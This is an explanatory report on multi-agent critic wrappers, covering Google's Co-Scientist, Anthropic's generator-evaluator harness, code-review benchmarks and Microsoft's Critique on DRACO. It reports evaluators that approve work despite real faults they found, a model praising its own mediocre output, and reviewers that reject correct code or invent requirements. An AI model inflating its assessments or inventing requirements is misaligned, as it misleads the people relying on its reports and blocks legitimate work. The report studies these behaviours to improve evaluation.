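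The supervisor periodically counts the hypotheses and checks whether new ideas or revised ones are doing better. It uses these figures to allocate computing time and decide when to stop. The scientist receives a ranked list and a research overview, and can add reviews or rival hypotheses during the run. For one of the leukaemia studies described below, experts spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours choosing among the results.

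### How the tournament works

In each match, the ranking agent decides which of two hypotheses is better. It compares top-ranked hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn to save computation. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritises new and top-ranked ones.

The results update an Elo rating, a measure devised for chess players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, the standard formula gives A an expected score of

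E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S − E)

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one result can move a rating.

Every hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1200. Suppose a new hypothesis meets a rival rated 1400, and K is 32 (an illustrative value). Its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and moves to 1224, while its rival drops to 1376. If it loses, it drops by only about 8 points, because a loss was more likely.

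With this formula, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 however good the hypotheses are. A rating shows how a hypothesis compares with others in the same tournament, so even a pool of poor hypotheses would have a top-rated one.

### Turning repeated criticism into instructions

The meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that recur in the reviews and debates. The wrapper adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round. As in Reflexion, the model's parameters stay the same, but the summary draws on many hypotheses instead of one agent's failed attempts.

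Suppose the system is looking for an existing drug to treat ALS, and one candidate can't pass from the blood into the brain. Perhaps 90% of reviews would mention this. Once the meta-review has recorded the problem, every later review should include a check for it. The generation agent can use the same feedback to avoid proposing such drugs, though it applies it selectively so that its ideas don't fit past criticism too closely.

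The same mechanism could spread a mistake. If the reflection agent often raises an unsound objection, the meta-review may turn it into a standing instruction, and good hypotheses would then lose matches because of it.

### Ratings the system gives its own ideas

Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings across 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They divided each run into ten equal periods and found that later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. But the ranking agent assigns those ratings, and the evolution agent revises the top-rated hypotheses. Ratings would therefore rise even if the revisions only fitted the ranking agent's criteria more closely, without making the hypotheses better.

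When Google first described the system, it reported that higher-rated answers to GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, were more likely to be correct. This agreement with an outside measure makes the ratings more meaningful, but the system is meant for questions that, unlike those in GPQA, have no settled answers.

Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 harder goals and supplied their own best guesses at the answers. These guesses competed in the tournament with answers from other models, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually overtook both. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1 remained competitive while using much less computation. Four other model judges, two from OpenAI and two from Google, also preferred Co-Scientist's output on average. This makes it less likely that the result reflects only the ranking agent's biases, though different model judges can share biases.

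### What experts preferred

The experts also ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 of these goals, without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. It also had the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

Its lead was very small. If the experts had ranked the systems at random, each would be expected to average 2.5. Over 11 goals, an average rank of 2.36 means the ranks add up to about 26, compared with 27.5 expected by chance. Gottweis and colleagues call for larger studies to reach reliable conclusions.

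### Leukaemia drugs

Laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. The first set looked for drugs developed for other purposes that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for testing. Three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells.

Binimetinib was already known as a possible leukaemia treatment. In an earlier clinical trial, it had limited effect in heavily pretreated patients whose leukaemia had a particular mutation. Co-Scientist suggested using the drug as a first treatment instead, but in a later analysis recommended it for frail, heavily pretreated patients, who sound much like those in the trial.

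The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against this leukaemia, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts picked three of its suggestions, and one of these, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table gives the concentration that halved cell growth, in nanomoles per litre, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration |
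|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control line, TK6. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 needed higher doses than the control, so a dose high enough to work against those cells would probably harm healthy ones first. The results for the two unsuccessful drugs come from MOLM-13, the line that KIRA6 affected least, so those drugs may have had little chance of showing an effect.

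Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, most of the drugs strengthened one another's effects. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against one another.

Each experiment had three independent repeats, which is normal for early screening. The paper doesn't report the same tests on drugs that experts picked without the system, or on drugs picked at random. The success rates of three in five and one in three therefore don't show whether Co-Scientist chose better than a specialist would have. The rates also depend partly on which suggestions the experts chose to test.

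### Liver fibrosis and a finding already made

In the second set of tests, Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The targets were epigenetic modifiers, proteins that affect which genes are active. Experts selected three top-ranked targets, and the system identified drugs that act on them. Drugs for two of the three reduced signs of fibrosis in organoids, small lab-grown clusters of human liver cells, without poisoning the cells.

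One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for a cancer. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that vorinostat reduced certain changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA, by 91%. This doesn't mean it removed 91% of the scarring.

For the third test, researchers at Imperial College London used a question they had already answered in unpublished work. Pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs can move between bacteria, carrying genes that make the bacteria more dangerous or resistant to antibiotics. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked how the same cf-PICIs came to be in so many species. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and so can enter more species. This matched the researchers'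 finding.

The main objection is that much of the answer had already been published. In 2023, the same laboratory published evidence that cf-PICIs make their own protein shells but take their tails from phages. A reader who knew this and was asked how cf-PICIs reach so many species would have good reason to suspect that they use tails from different phages.

The published work had not taken that last step, however, and Co-Scientist is meant to connect known findings. Specialists had also thought the step worth testing and publishing. The match is evidence that the system can draw a useful inference from the literature, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the system made a discovery from minimal information. It also covers only one question, posed by people who knew that it had an answer, so it can't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right when nobody knows the answer.

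### How much the critic contributed

Gottweis and colleagues also tested individual parts of the wrapper by removing or simplifying them. Several of these tests use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher review score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reviewer would get 1.

| Part tested | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
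| Web search for the critic | Novelty score for ideas already published (lower is better) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Web search for the critic | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Meta-review | AUC on GPQA Diamond | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Meta-review | AUC on a purpose-built set | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |

Search made a large difference to judging novelty, because a hypothesis alone doesn't show whether someone has already published it. Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature, so its critic can still miss earlier work behind a paywall or unpublished failed experiments.

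Search barely changed how well the critic recognised correct answers. With an AUC of 0.651, it would still rank an incorrect solution above a correct one in about one pair in three. Repeated comparisons can't remove mistakes that all the roles share, and in this study every role ran on Gemini 2.0.

None of these tests separates the effect of criticism from that of extra sampling. The evolution agent's gain of 4.5 points comes with extra model calls, and the main paper doesn't compare it with using those calls to generate more first drafts. The expert study has the same limitation, because the other models didn't generate a large pool of hypotheses and pick the best.

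A fairer test would give the generation agent the whole budget and use the same tournament to choose a winner, with no reviews or revisions. Experts could then compare that winner with Co-Scientist's usual output without knowing which was which. If they had no preference, most of the benefit would come from generating many ideas and choosing among them.

### Publication and successors

*Nature* published the paper in May 2026, after companion papers on liver fibrosis and gene transfer appeared in other journals. The laboratory work involved researchers at Stanford and Imperial, but leading members of those teams also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. Outsiders can't easily rebuild the system because Google hasn't released the full code, though the paper includes pseudocode and the prompts.

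The same week, Google began opening access to Hypothesis Generation, a tool built on Co-Scientist. Engadget's *Google debuts AI-powered tools to optimize scientific research workflows* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the tool's claims are "deeply verified" and come with clickable citations. A link helps a scientist check a claim, but a real paper may not contain the result a model cites it for, as Aletheia's errors show.

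On the same day, *Nature* also published a paper on Robin, another system with several agents. According to Nature Asia, Robin suggested follow-up experiments that identified possible drug targets. As with Co-Scientist, a scientist stays involved throughout, and any treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings from such systems, but that the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Co-Scientist's feedback comes mainly from reviews and debates that its own agents write. Gottweis and colleagues list training on experimental results and connecting the system to automated laboratories as future work.

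## Building software with a generator and an evaluator: Anthropic's harness

A finished program is easier to test than a hypothesis about a disease, because a critic can open it and use it. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a wrapper based on this idea in *Harness design for long-running application development*. The harness pairs a generator (the proposer) with an evaluator (the critic). This pairing comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones, but the harness doesn't change either model's parameters.

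Rajasekaran noticed that Claude confidently praised its own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no test to show that the praise is wrong. The harness therefore uses a separate evaluator. This evaluator was also lenient at first, but making it sceptical proved much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

### Grading a web page

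The first version designed web pages. Models answer the question "Is this design beautiful?" inconsistently, so Rajasekaran wrote four criteria to replace it:

- Design quality: the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- Originality: the page shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, and so do habits typical of AI output, such as purple gradients over white cards.
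- Craft: technical basics such as spacing and contrast are sound.
- Functionality: users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

The first two counted more because Claude already did well on the others. The evaluator's prompt also included example designs with detailed scores, which brought its judgements closer to Rajasekaran's and made them more consistent from round to round.

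In each round, the generator writes a page and the evaluator opens it in a browser through Playwright, a tool that lets software click, type and take screenshots. The evaluator scores the page on each criterion and writes a critique. The generator then refines the design if the scores are going well, or starts again in a different style if they aren't. Runs had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. For a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

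Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

Even the first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. The generator, like the evaluator, had the criteria in its prompt, so part of the improvement came from better instructions rather than criticism. The same was true of the Self-Refine task whose first prompt left out a requirement. As a side effect, telling the models that the best designs are "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

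### From one sentence to an application

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran prompted the planner to be ambitious in scope but to include little technical detail, because a technical mistake in the specification would carry over into everything built on it. The generator then builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

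Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree on what "done" means. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until both accept it as the sprint's contract. They communicate by writing files that the other agent reads and answers. The evaluator challenges excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases at this point, according to AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), the write-up of a talk by Anthropic's Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson.

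After the generator has built the feature, the evaluator uses the running application as a customer would and checks the server and stored data. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each of which has a minimum score. If a sprint falls below any minimum, it fails and the generator receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

### The game maker

Rajasekaran gave the same request to the harness and to a single agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The request was for a tool for making retro video games, with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games. The times and costs come from *Harness design for long-running application development*.

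| | Single agent | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Playing the game | Characters appeared but did not respond | Playable, with faulty collisions and a wall too high to jump |

The single agent's application looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play the game. The code connecting the characters to the game engine was broken, and nothing on the screen showed it.

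The harness's evaluator found that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the drag began and ended. It also found that the delete key did nothing, because the code required two selections and a click made only one. A third fault it caught was that a request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker said in the talk that this last fault had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria, so the evaluator could name the exact behaviour that failed.

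This was one run of each system, judged by the harness's designer. The harness's run cost as much as 22 attempts by the single agent. The two systems were also building different products, because the planner had turned the request into a specification with 16 features over ten sprints. Planning may account for much of the difference. In *AgentForge* (2026), a system that fixes software faults, removing the planner brought results down almost to those of a single agent. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that systems with several agents wrote more complete software, while single agents wrote software that ran more reliably.

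A fairer test would give the single agent the planner's specification, a browser, a $200 budget, and an instruction to play the game before finishing. People would then compare several runs of each system without knowing which system had made which application.

*EdgeBench* (2026) comes closer to this, with a 12-hour limit for every setup. In one setup, the wrapper repeatedly started a fresh agent on the same files and gave it a judge's feedback on the work so far. This often beat a single continuing session, though not on every task or with both models. In another setup, the agent set itself a goal and kept it active until it had validated the result. This also often beat a single continuing session, which suggests that some of the benefit came from keeping track of the task.

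### Making the evaluator stricter

"Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent," Rajasekaran writes. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

Rajasekaran tuned the evaluator by reading its logs, finding where its judgement differed from a person's, and changing the prompt to correct the differences. Its grading seemed reasonable after several rounds, but it still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

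This procedure tunes the evaluator to one person's standards, and Rajasekaran gives no figures for how many faults the evaluator missed or how many it reported that weren't there. As with CriticGPT, a stricter critic is likely to report more faults that aren't there, and each one could start an expensive round of rebuilding. Page designs tended to become more complex from round to round, as the generator responded to criticism with more ambitious work.

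### How a stronger model changed the harness

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while Rajasekaran was trying to simplify the harness. A drastically reduced version had already failed to match the original's performance, and cutting so much had made it hard to tell which parts mattered. Rajasekaran therefore removed one part at a time, reasoning that each part reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

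Anthropic removed the sprints first because the new model could build for over two hours without having the work divided for it. The evaluator now reviewed the application only after a complete build. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to the limit of what the generator could do, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably, and on those the evaluator only added time and cost. The evaluator still helped with the hardest parts. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth the cost when the current model can't do the task reliably by itself.

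The simplified harness then built a program for composing, recording and mixing music in a web browser:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First review | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second review | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third review | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
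| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The first review praised the application but found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and that there were no panels for playing instruments and no graphical controls for effects. The second found that the record button switched on without capturing sound, and that users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging an edge.

The three reviews cost $10.39, about 8% of the total, but led to $42.77 of further building. The reviews and the further building together raised the cost by 74% over planning and a single build. Some of that money was well spent, because the reviews found missing features that the specification had explicitly required. Rajasekaran doesn't report what the generator would have achieved if it had instead continued for another hour and a half with an instruction to compare its work with the specification.

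The evaluator could operate the application's controls but couldn't hear the music. According to AI Engineer, people who listened thought the application was well developed but the music was poor.

### Which model writes and which reviews

A controlled experiment supports Rajasekaran's rule. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 contest problems and review their own and each other's drafts. The reviewer could not run anything. It read the problem and the draft, then returned a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

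| Writer | Reviewer | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 82.8% |

Review helped the weaker writer a great deal. Claude's drafts left only ten failures to repair, and its own review broke as many programs as it fixed. Review by GPT-5.5 made the results worse, and in one case it replaced a working method with one that failed. Helpful reviews more often kept the draft's structure and corrected a single flaw. Xiang and colleagues suspect that requiring the reviewer to write a complete program encouraged needless rewriting, and they propose first asking it whether to intervene.

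Claude alone scored highest and had one of the lowest costs, at $0.23 per problem. A GPT-5.5 draft reviewed by Claude cost $0.44 and scored slightly lower. A designer who can afford the stronger model as a reviewer should therefore first try it as the writer. The experiment covers only one pair of models, and because one was much stronger, the results don't show whether the models' order or their ability made the difference.

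### Reading code and running it

A reviewer that only reads a draft may not improve it. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested several arrangements on 105 contest problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. A single draft was right 77% of the time. Adding either self-criticism or a separate reviewer left the score at 77%, and two independent reviewers gave 75%. The score reached 87% when a second agent criticised the review before the writer acted on it.

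On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software, the same arrangement raised the share fixed from 71.6% to 75.2%. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as a single agent, and Qiu and Gill did not test the single agent with a comparable number of tokens.

Their second critic had a weakness similar to that of Rajasekaran's early evaluator. When the two agents reviewed code changes written by people, the critic raised a real fault, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The pair's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on this task was 0.457, lower than the 0.495 of a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill then made the critic state whether it had evidence for an objection, and made the reviewer support any disputed fault with code or drop it. The score rose to 0.533.

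Criticism could also lead the agent to do more than the task required. One task was to add an option to a function that writes tables. The agent produced a correct patch without review, but with review it also handled a situation that the reviewer had imagined, and the larger patch failed the tests.

Tests are usually much better than a model's opinion at telling correct programs from wrong ones. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) measured how much more often each kind of check passed a correct program than a wrong one (Youden's J). On contest problems, the public tests scored between 0.70 and 0.93, depending on the model that wrote the program. A model critic scored between −0.10 and 0.58, and below 0.13 in seven of ten cases. The comparison favours tests, because hidden tests of a similar kind decided which programs counted as correct. Many real tasks also lack ready-made tests.

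Running code improves it only if the agent makes good use of the result. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), two commercial agents changed their code after only 49.2% of runs (67.5% for Claude Code and 31.0% for OpenAI's Codex). Some of the other runs must have passed and left nothing to correct, but even when the agents responded to a failure, they often didn't fix it. The results from *AgentForge* are more encouraging. Its tester and debugger together contributed more than any other part, although the benefit levelled off after two retries.

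### Faults that aren't there

Most controlled tests of code reviewers find them too strict, the opposite of what Rajasekaran saw. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models reviewing code that describes computer hardware rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Individual models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct code. One model missed no bugs but rejected 13% of the correct code.

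The reviewers misapplied the language's rules, objected to constructions it allows and invented requirements that weren't in the specification. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists similar reasons for rejecting correct programs, including unlikely edge cases and complaints about speed or readability when the task set no standard for either.

Software developers have the same problem with AI code reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewing agent, that developers had responded to. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because the comment was wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change. The study excluded comments that developers ignored or acted on without replying, so the acceptance rate across all comments may be different.

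Differences between tasks may explain why evaluators seem lenient in one setting and harsh in another. A reviewer of a short function has little to explore, and asking it for faults encourages it to produce some. In a large application, many faults appear only after a particular series of clicks, so an evaluator that tests superficially will miss them and approve the application.

### Finding faults by using the application

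In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models test web applications in a browser when they have to write their own checklist. Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Rajasekaran's first harness, found 16.5% of the defects, and only 33.0% of the defects it reported were real. Its checklist covered 63% of the items on a human-written one, so it missed many defects in features it had planned to test. All ten models tested did poorly, which supports Rajasekaran's low opinion of the untuned evaluator. The study doesn't show how much tuning would have helped.

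Newer models still struggle to find bugs that haven't been described to them. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 real bugs from open-source web applications, telling them only which area to examine and fix. The best of 15 agents repaired 59.0% of the bugs. Five agents that had repaired between 35.0% and 51.5% each repaired about 96% when given a description of the bug, so almost all their difficulty was in noticing what was wrong.

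In one application, a shared board never appeared in the recipient's sidebar. Claude Opus 5 found the empty sidebar but decided it was intended, because the existing unit tests expected no change there. Agents also rarely tested in a browser unless the prompt told them to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened one on 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. When the instruction was added, both used a browser on every task, and GLM 5.3's success rate rose from 31.5% to 43.5%.

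Yao and colleagues checked the repairs with another model, which followed written steps in the browser and had explicit pass and fail conditions. Its verdicts were correct about 99% of the time, and checking cost $0.16 per task. This is good evidence for agreeing on detailed criteria, as the generator and evaluator do in Rajasekaran's sprint contracts. But in Yao and colleagues' test, people who had already reproduced each bug confirmed that the steps exposed it. The generator and evaluator write their contract before the code exists, so it may not cover a fault that neither expects.

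Even with clear instructions, models can make mistakes when testing an application in a browser. In *EvoWeb* (2026), people checked 300 verdicts that a model had reached by carrying out specific tests. They agreed with 95.0% of the 261 that they could judge from screenshots, but with only 38.5% of the 39 that required them to open the application themselves. *WebDevJudge* (2025) found that agents sometimes reported a working feature as broken because they had failed to operate it correctly.

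## Research reports reviewed by a second model: Microsoft's Critique

A critic can check a research report's claims against its sources, although the report can't be tested by running it like code. In March 2026, Microsoft added such a critic to Researcher, an agent in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that searches the web and a customer's work files, then writes long reports with citations. The feature, called Critique, uses one company's model to write the report and another company's model to review it.

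### How Critique and Council work

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, by a Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026), describes how one model plans the research, searches repeatedly and writes a draft. A second model checks whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether each key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. It then writes an improved report for the user. At launch, OpenAI's GPT wrote the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviewed it. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft as saying it expects the workflow to run in both directions eventually.

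The reviewer therefore both criticises and revises the report, which saves a call and avoids the risk of a separate reviser misinterpreting the criticism. But no later step checks the reviewer's changes. Microsoft's post says the review should improve the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", but the reviewer writes the final text, so it could drop a correct claim or misstate a source. Xiang and colleagues suspected the same arrangement caused needless rewriting in code review.

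Microsoft released a second feature, Council, at the same time. It has a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report on the same question. A judge model then compares the reports and writes a cover letter on where they agree, where they differ and what each adds. Neither model edits the other's work, so Council can't make a good report worse, but the user has to settle any disagreement. Even where the reports agree, they may be wrong, since both models may have relied on the same faulty source.

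Both features were still previews in late 2026. They are open only to organisations in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and an administrator must first allow Anthropic's models. Critique is the default where those models are enabled, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. In August, Microsoft moved the planned general release of both features from July to December on its product roadmap (*RM558538*, 2026, for Critique and *RM553213*, 2026, for Council). In November, it still listed Critique as in development.

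### The DRACO benchmark

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark from researchers at universities and at Perplexity, which has a competing research agent. Zhong and colleagues, in *DRACO* (2026), started with 1,000 requests to Perplexity's agent that they judged difficult because the user had reacted badly to an answer. A model removed personal details and made the requests more specific. For example, a few words about industrial automation became a detailed task on the Saudi market, covering its size, government policy and contracts won by Siemens and ABB. The final set has 100 tasks in 10 fields, including finance, law and medicine.

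Specialists wrote the scoring criteria with a model's help, an average of 39 for each task. About half concern facts, and the rest cover the depth of the analysis, the presentation and the citations. Each criterion has a weight, and about a tenth of them subtract points for faults. A judge model marks each one as met or unmet, and the score is

(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

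with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%. Suppose a task has three positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and one that subtracts 5 for a harmful recommendation. A report that meets the first two but makes the recommendation scores (10 + 6 − 5)/20, or 55%.

A false statement lowers the score only if it affects one of the criteria. A reviewer that adds material can therefore gain points where the additions meet the criteria, while some of its new mistakes may go unpenalised. The benchmark probably detects repairs more reliably than damage.

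### Microsoft's results

Researcher with Critique scored 57.4%, 7.0 points more than the 50.4% scored by the best system in the benchmark paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft also expresses this lead as 13.88% of Perplexity's score. The standard error was 1.90 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

Microsoft also compared Critique with Researcher running on a single model. Critique scored 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy. It improved citations too, and Microsoft reports all four gains as statistically significant.

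The gain was significant in eight of the ten fields. The exceptions were academic questions (p = 0.27) and "needle in a haystack" questions, which ask for facts that are hard to find (p = 0.16). Scores in those two fields varied widely, so a real gain could have gone undetected. A reviewer might also be less useful for finding obscure facts. In its post, Microsoft attributes the better citations mainly to better use of sources already in the report, and a reviewer working that way can't supply a fact the search missed.

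By a rough estimate, more than half of Researcher's 7-point lead over Perplexity came from parts of Microsoft's product other than Critique. This assumes that Microsoft scored each of the four categories out of 100, as the benchmark paper does. The overall gain from Critique should then be close to the average gain across the categories, which is just under 3 points. Without Critique, Researcher would have scored 54% or 55%, about 4 points above Perplexity.

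### Comparing one product with another

Researcher and Perplexity's agent use different models, search tools and prompts, and they also differ in whether a second model reviews the draft. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in two setups. With the judge that Microsoft later used, it scored 42.7% with ordinary search and code tools and 50.4% inside Perplexity's agent. Perplexity's software therefore added 7.7 points to the same model, slightly more than Microsoft's whole lead. Zhong and colleagues warn that their scores don't show which part of a product is responsible for the result.

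Microsoft took its rivals' scores from the paper instead of running the systems again. The OpenAI agents in that comparison ran on o3 and o4-mini, models from 2025. The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* points out that Microsoft left out a newer OpenAI version based on GPT-5, which was already available. Microsoft described its result as "best in class", but the comparison covered only the systems in one paper.

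Perplexity's part in designing the benchmark gave Microsoft no obvious advantage. The designers sent a task back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it, which made the benchmark harder for that agent in particular. However, the tasks and criteria were already public when Microsoft reported its results, so a developer could have adjusted its prompts to suit them. A test on unpublished tasks would rule this out.

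### The choice of judge

Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, with the settings published in the benchmark paper. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges that Zhong and colleagues had tried, so Microsoft didn't choose the judge that would give the highest score. The table shows how much the judge affected some of the original results, in per cent.

| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
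|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with tools | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, on o3 | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with tools | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |

The paper describes the ranking as stable, and the top four systems did keep their order. But OpenAI's agent was 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini was the judge and 9.3 points behind when Claude was. *Autorubric* (2026) found a similar problem on another research benchmark, where the gap between Google's and OpenAI's agents was significant with one judge but not with another.

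Models may favour text that resembles their own. A GPT judge might therefore have favoured Microsoft over Perplexity, because Researcher's report began as a GPT draft and Perplexity's agent ran on Claude. In the comparison with single-model Researcher, the same preference could have worked against Critique, because Claude had revised the text. A judge from a third company would avoid the most obvious source of this bias.

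Later scores on the benchmark have the same problem. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of them, noted in mid-2026 that the top entries were Anthropic models graded by an Anthropic model, and that companies had reported their own results.

### What the second model added

The comparison with single-model Researcher comes closer to isolating the effect of the review, but the second model's pass also adds computation. Microsoft doesn't report the time or tokens that either version used, or how the single model would have done with the same amount of computation. The gain of about 3 points could therefore come from the second model's criticism or simply from more work on the report.

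Another possibility is that Claude would have done better by writing the report itself, as it did with programs in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. Microsoft's post doesn't include a score for Claude as the only model in Researcher.

No independent evaluation of Critique appears to have been published by November 2026. A test of a different wrapper on the same 100 tasks shows why the missing comparison matters. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer each question separately. One call to Grok 4.6 organised the claims, disagreements and sources, and a second call wrote a final answer from those notes. None of the models could search, and a DeepSeek model scored the answers on a five-level scale, so the scores aren't comparable with Microsoft's.

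The combined answers scored 71.0, 6.2 points above GPT alone and 8.3 above Gemini alone. But Claude alone scored 70.5, and the combined answers beat it on 49 tasks and lost to it on 49. The 95% interval for the average difference was −0.7 to 1.6 points. The wrapper would have looked like a clear success if Wu and colleagues had compared it only with GPT. It also generated almost three times as many tokens as Claude.

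Combining the answers also lost information. The final answer met a criterion 99% of the time when all three answers had met it, but 51% of the time when only one had. Microsoft's Council avoids this loss by keeping both reports, although a user who reads only the cover letter may still miss something.

One task shows how careful reviewing can lower a benchmark score. The question was which insurance provider was best for investigative journalists in the Balkans, and whether a €15,000 budget was enough. The notes included advice not to rank insurers without comparing their policy wording, so the final answer gave conditional advice. It scored 57.4, and the three original answers scored 57.5, 61.0 and 65.8. A reader might reasonably prefer the more cautious answer. Critique also demands strong evidence for each claim, so a change in its score may not match the change in how trustworthy the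 report is.

### A decisive test

A better test would keep the search tools the same and reuse each GPT draft in every setup that starts from one. It would then compare Critique with several alternatives, each with the same total budget:

| Alternative to GPT drafting and Claude reviewing | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| GPT continues researching and revising, with no separate review | Whether the extra computation explains the gain |
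| GPT reviews its own draft, using Critique's instructions | Whether the reviewer needs to be a different model |
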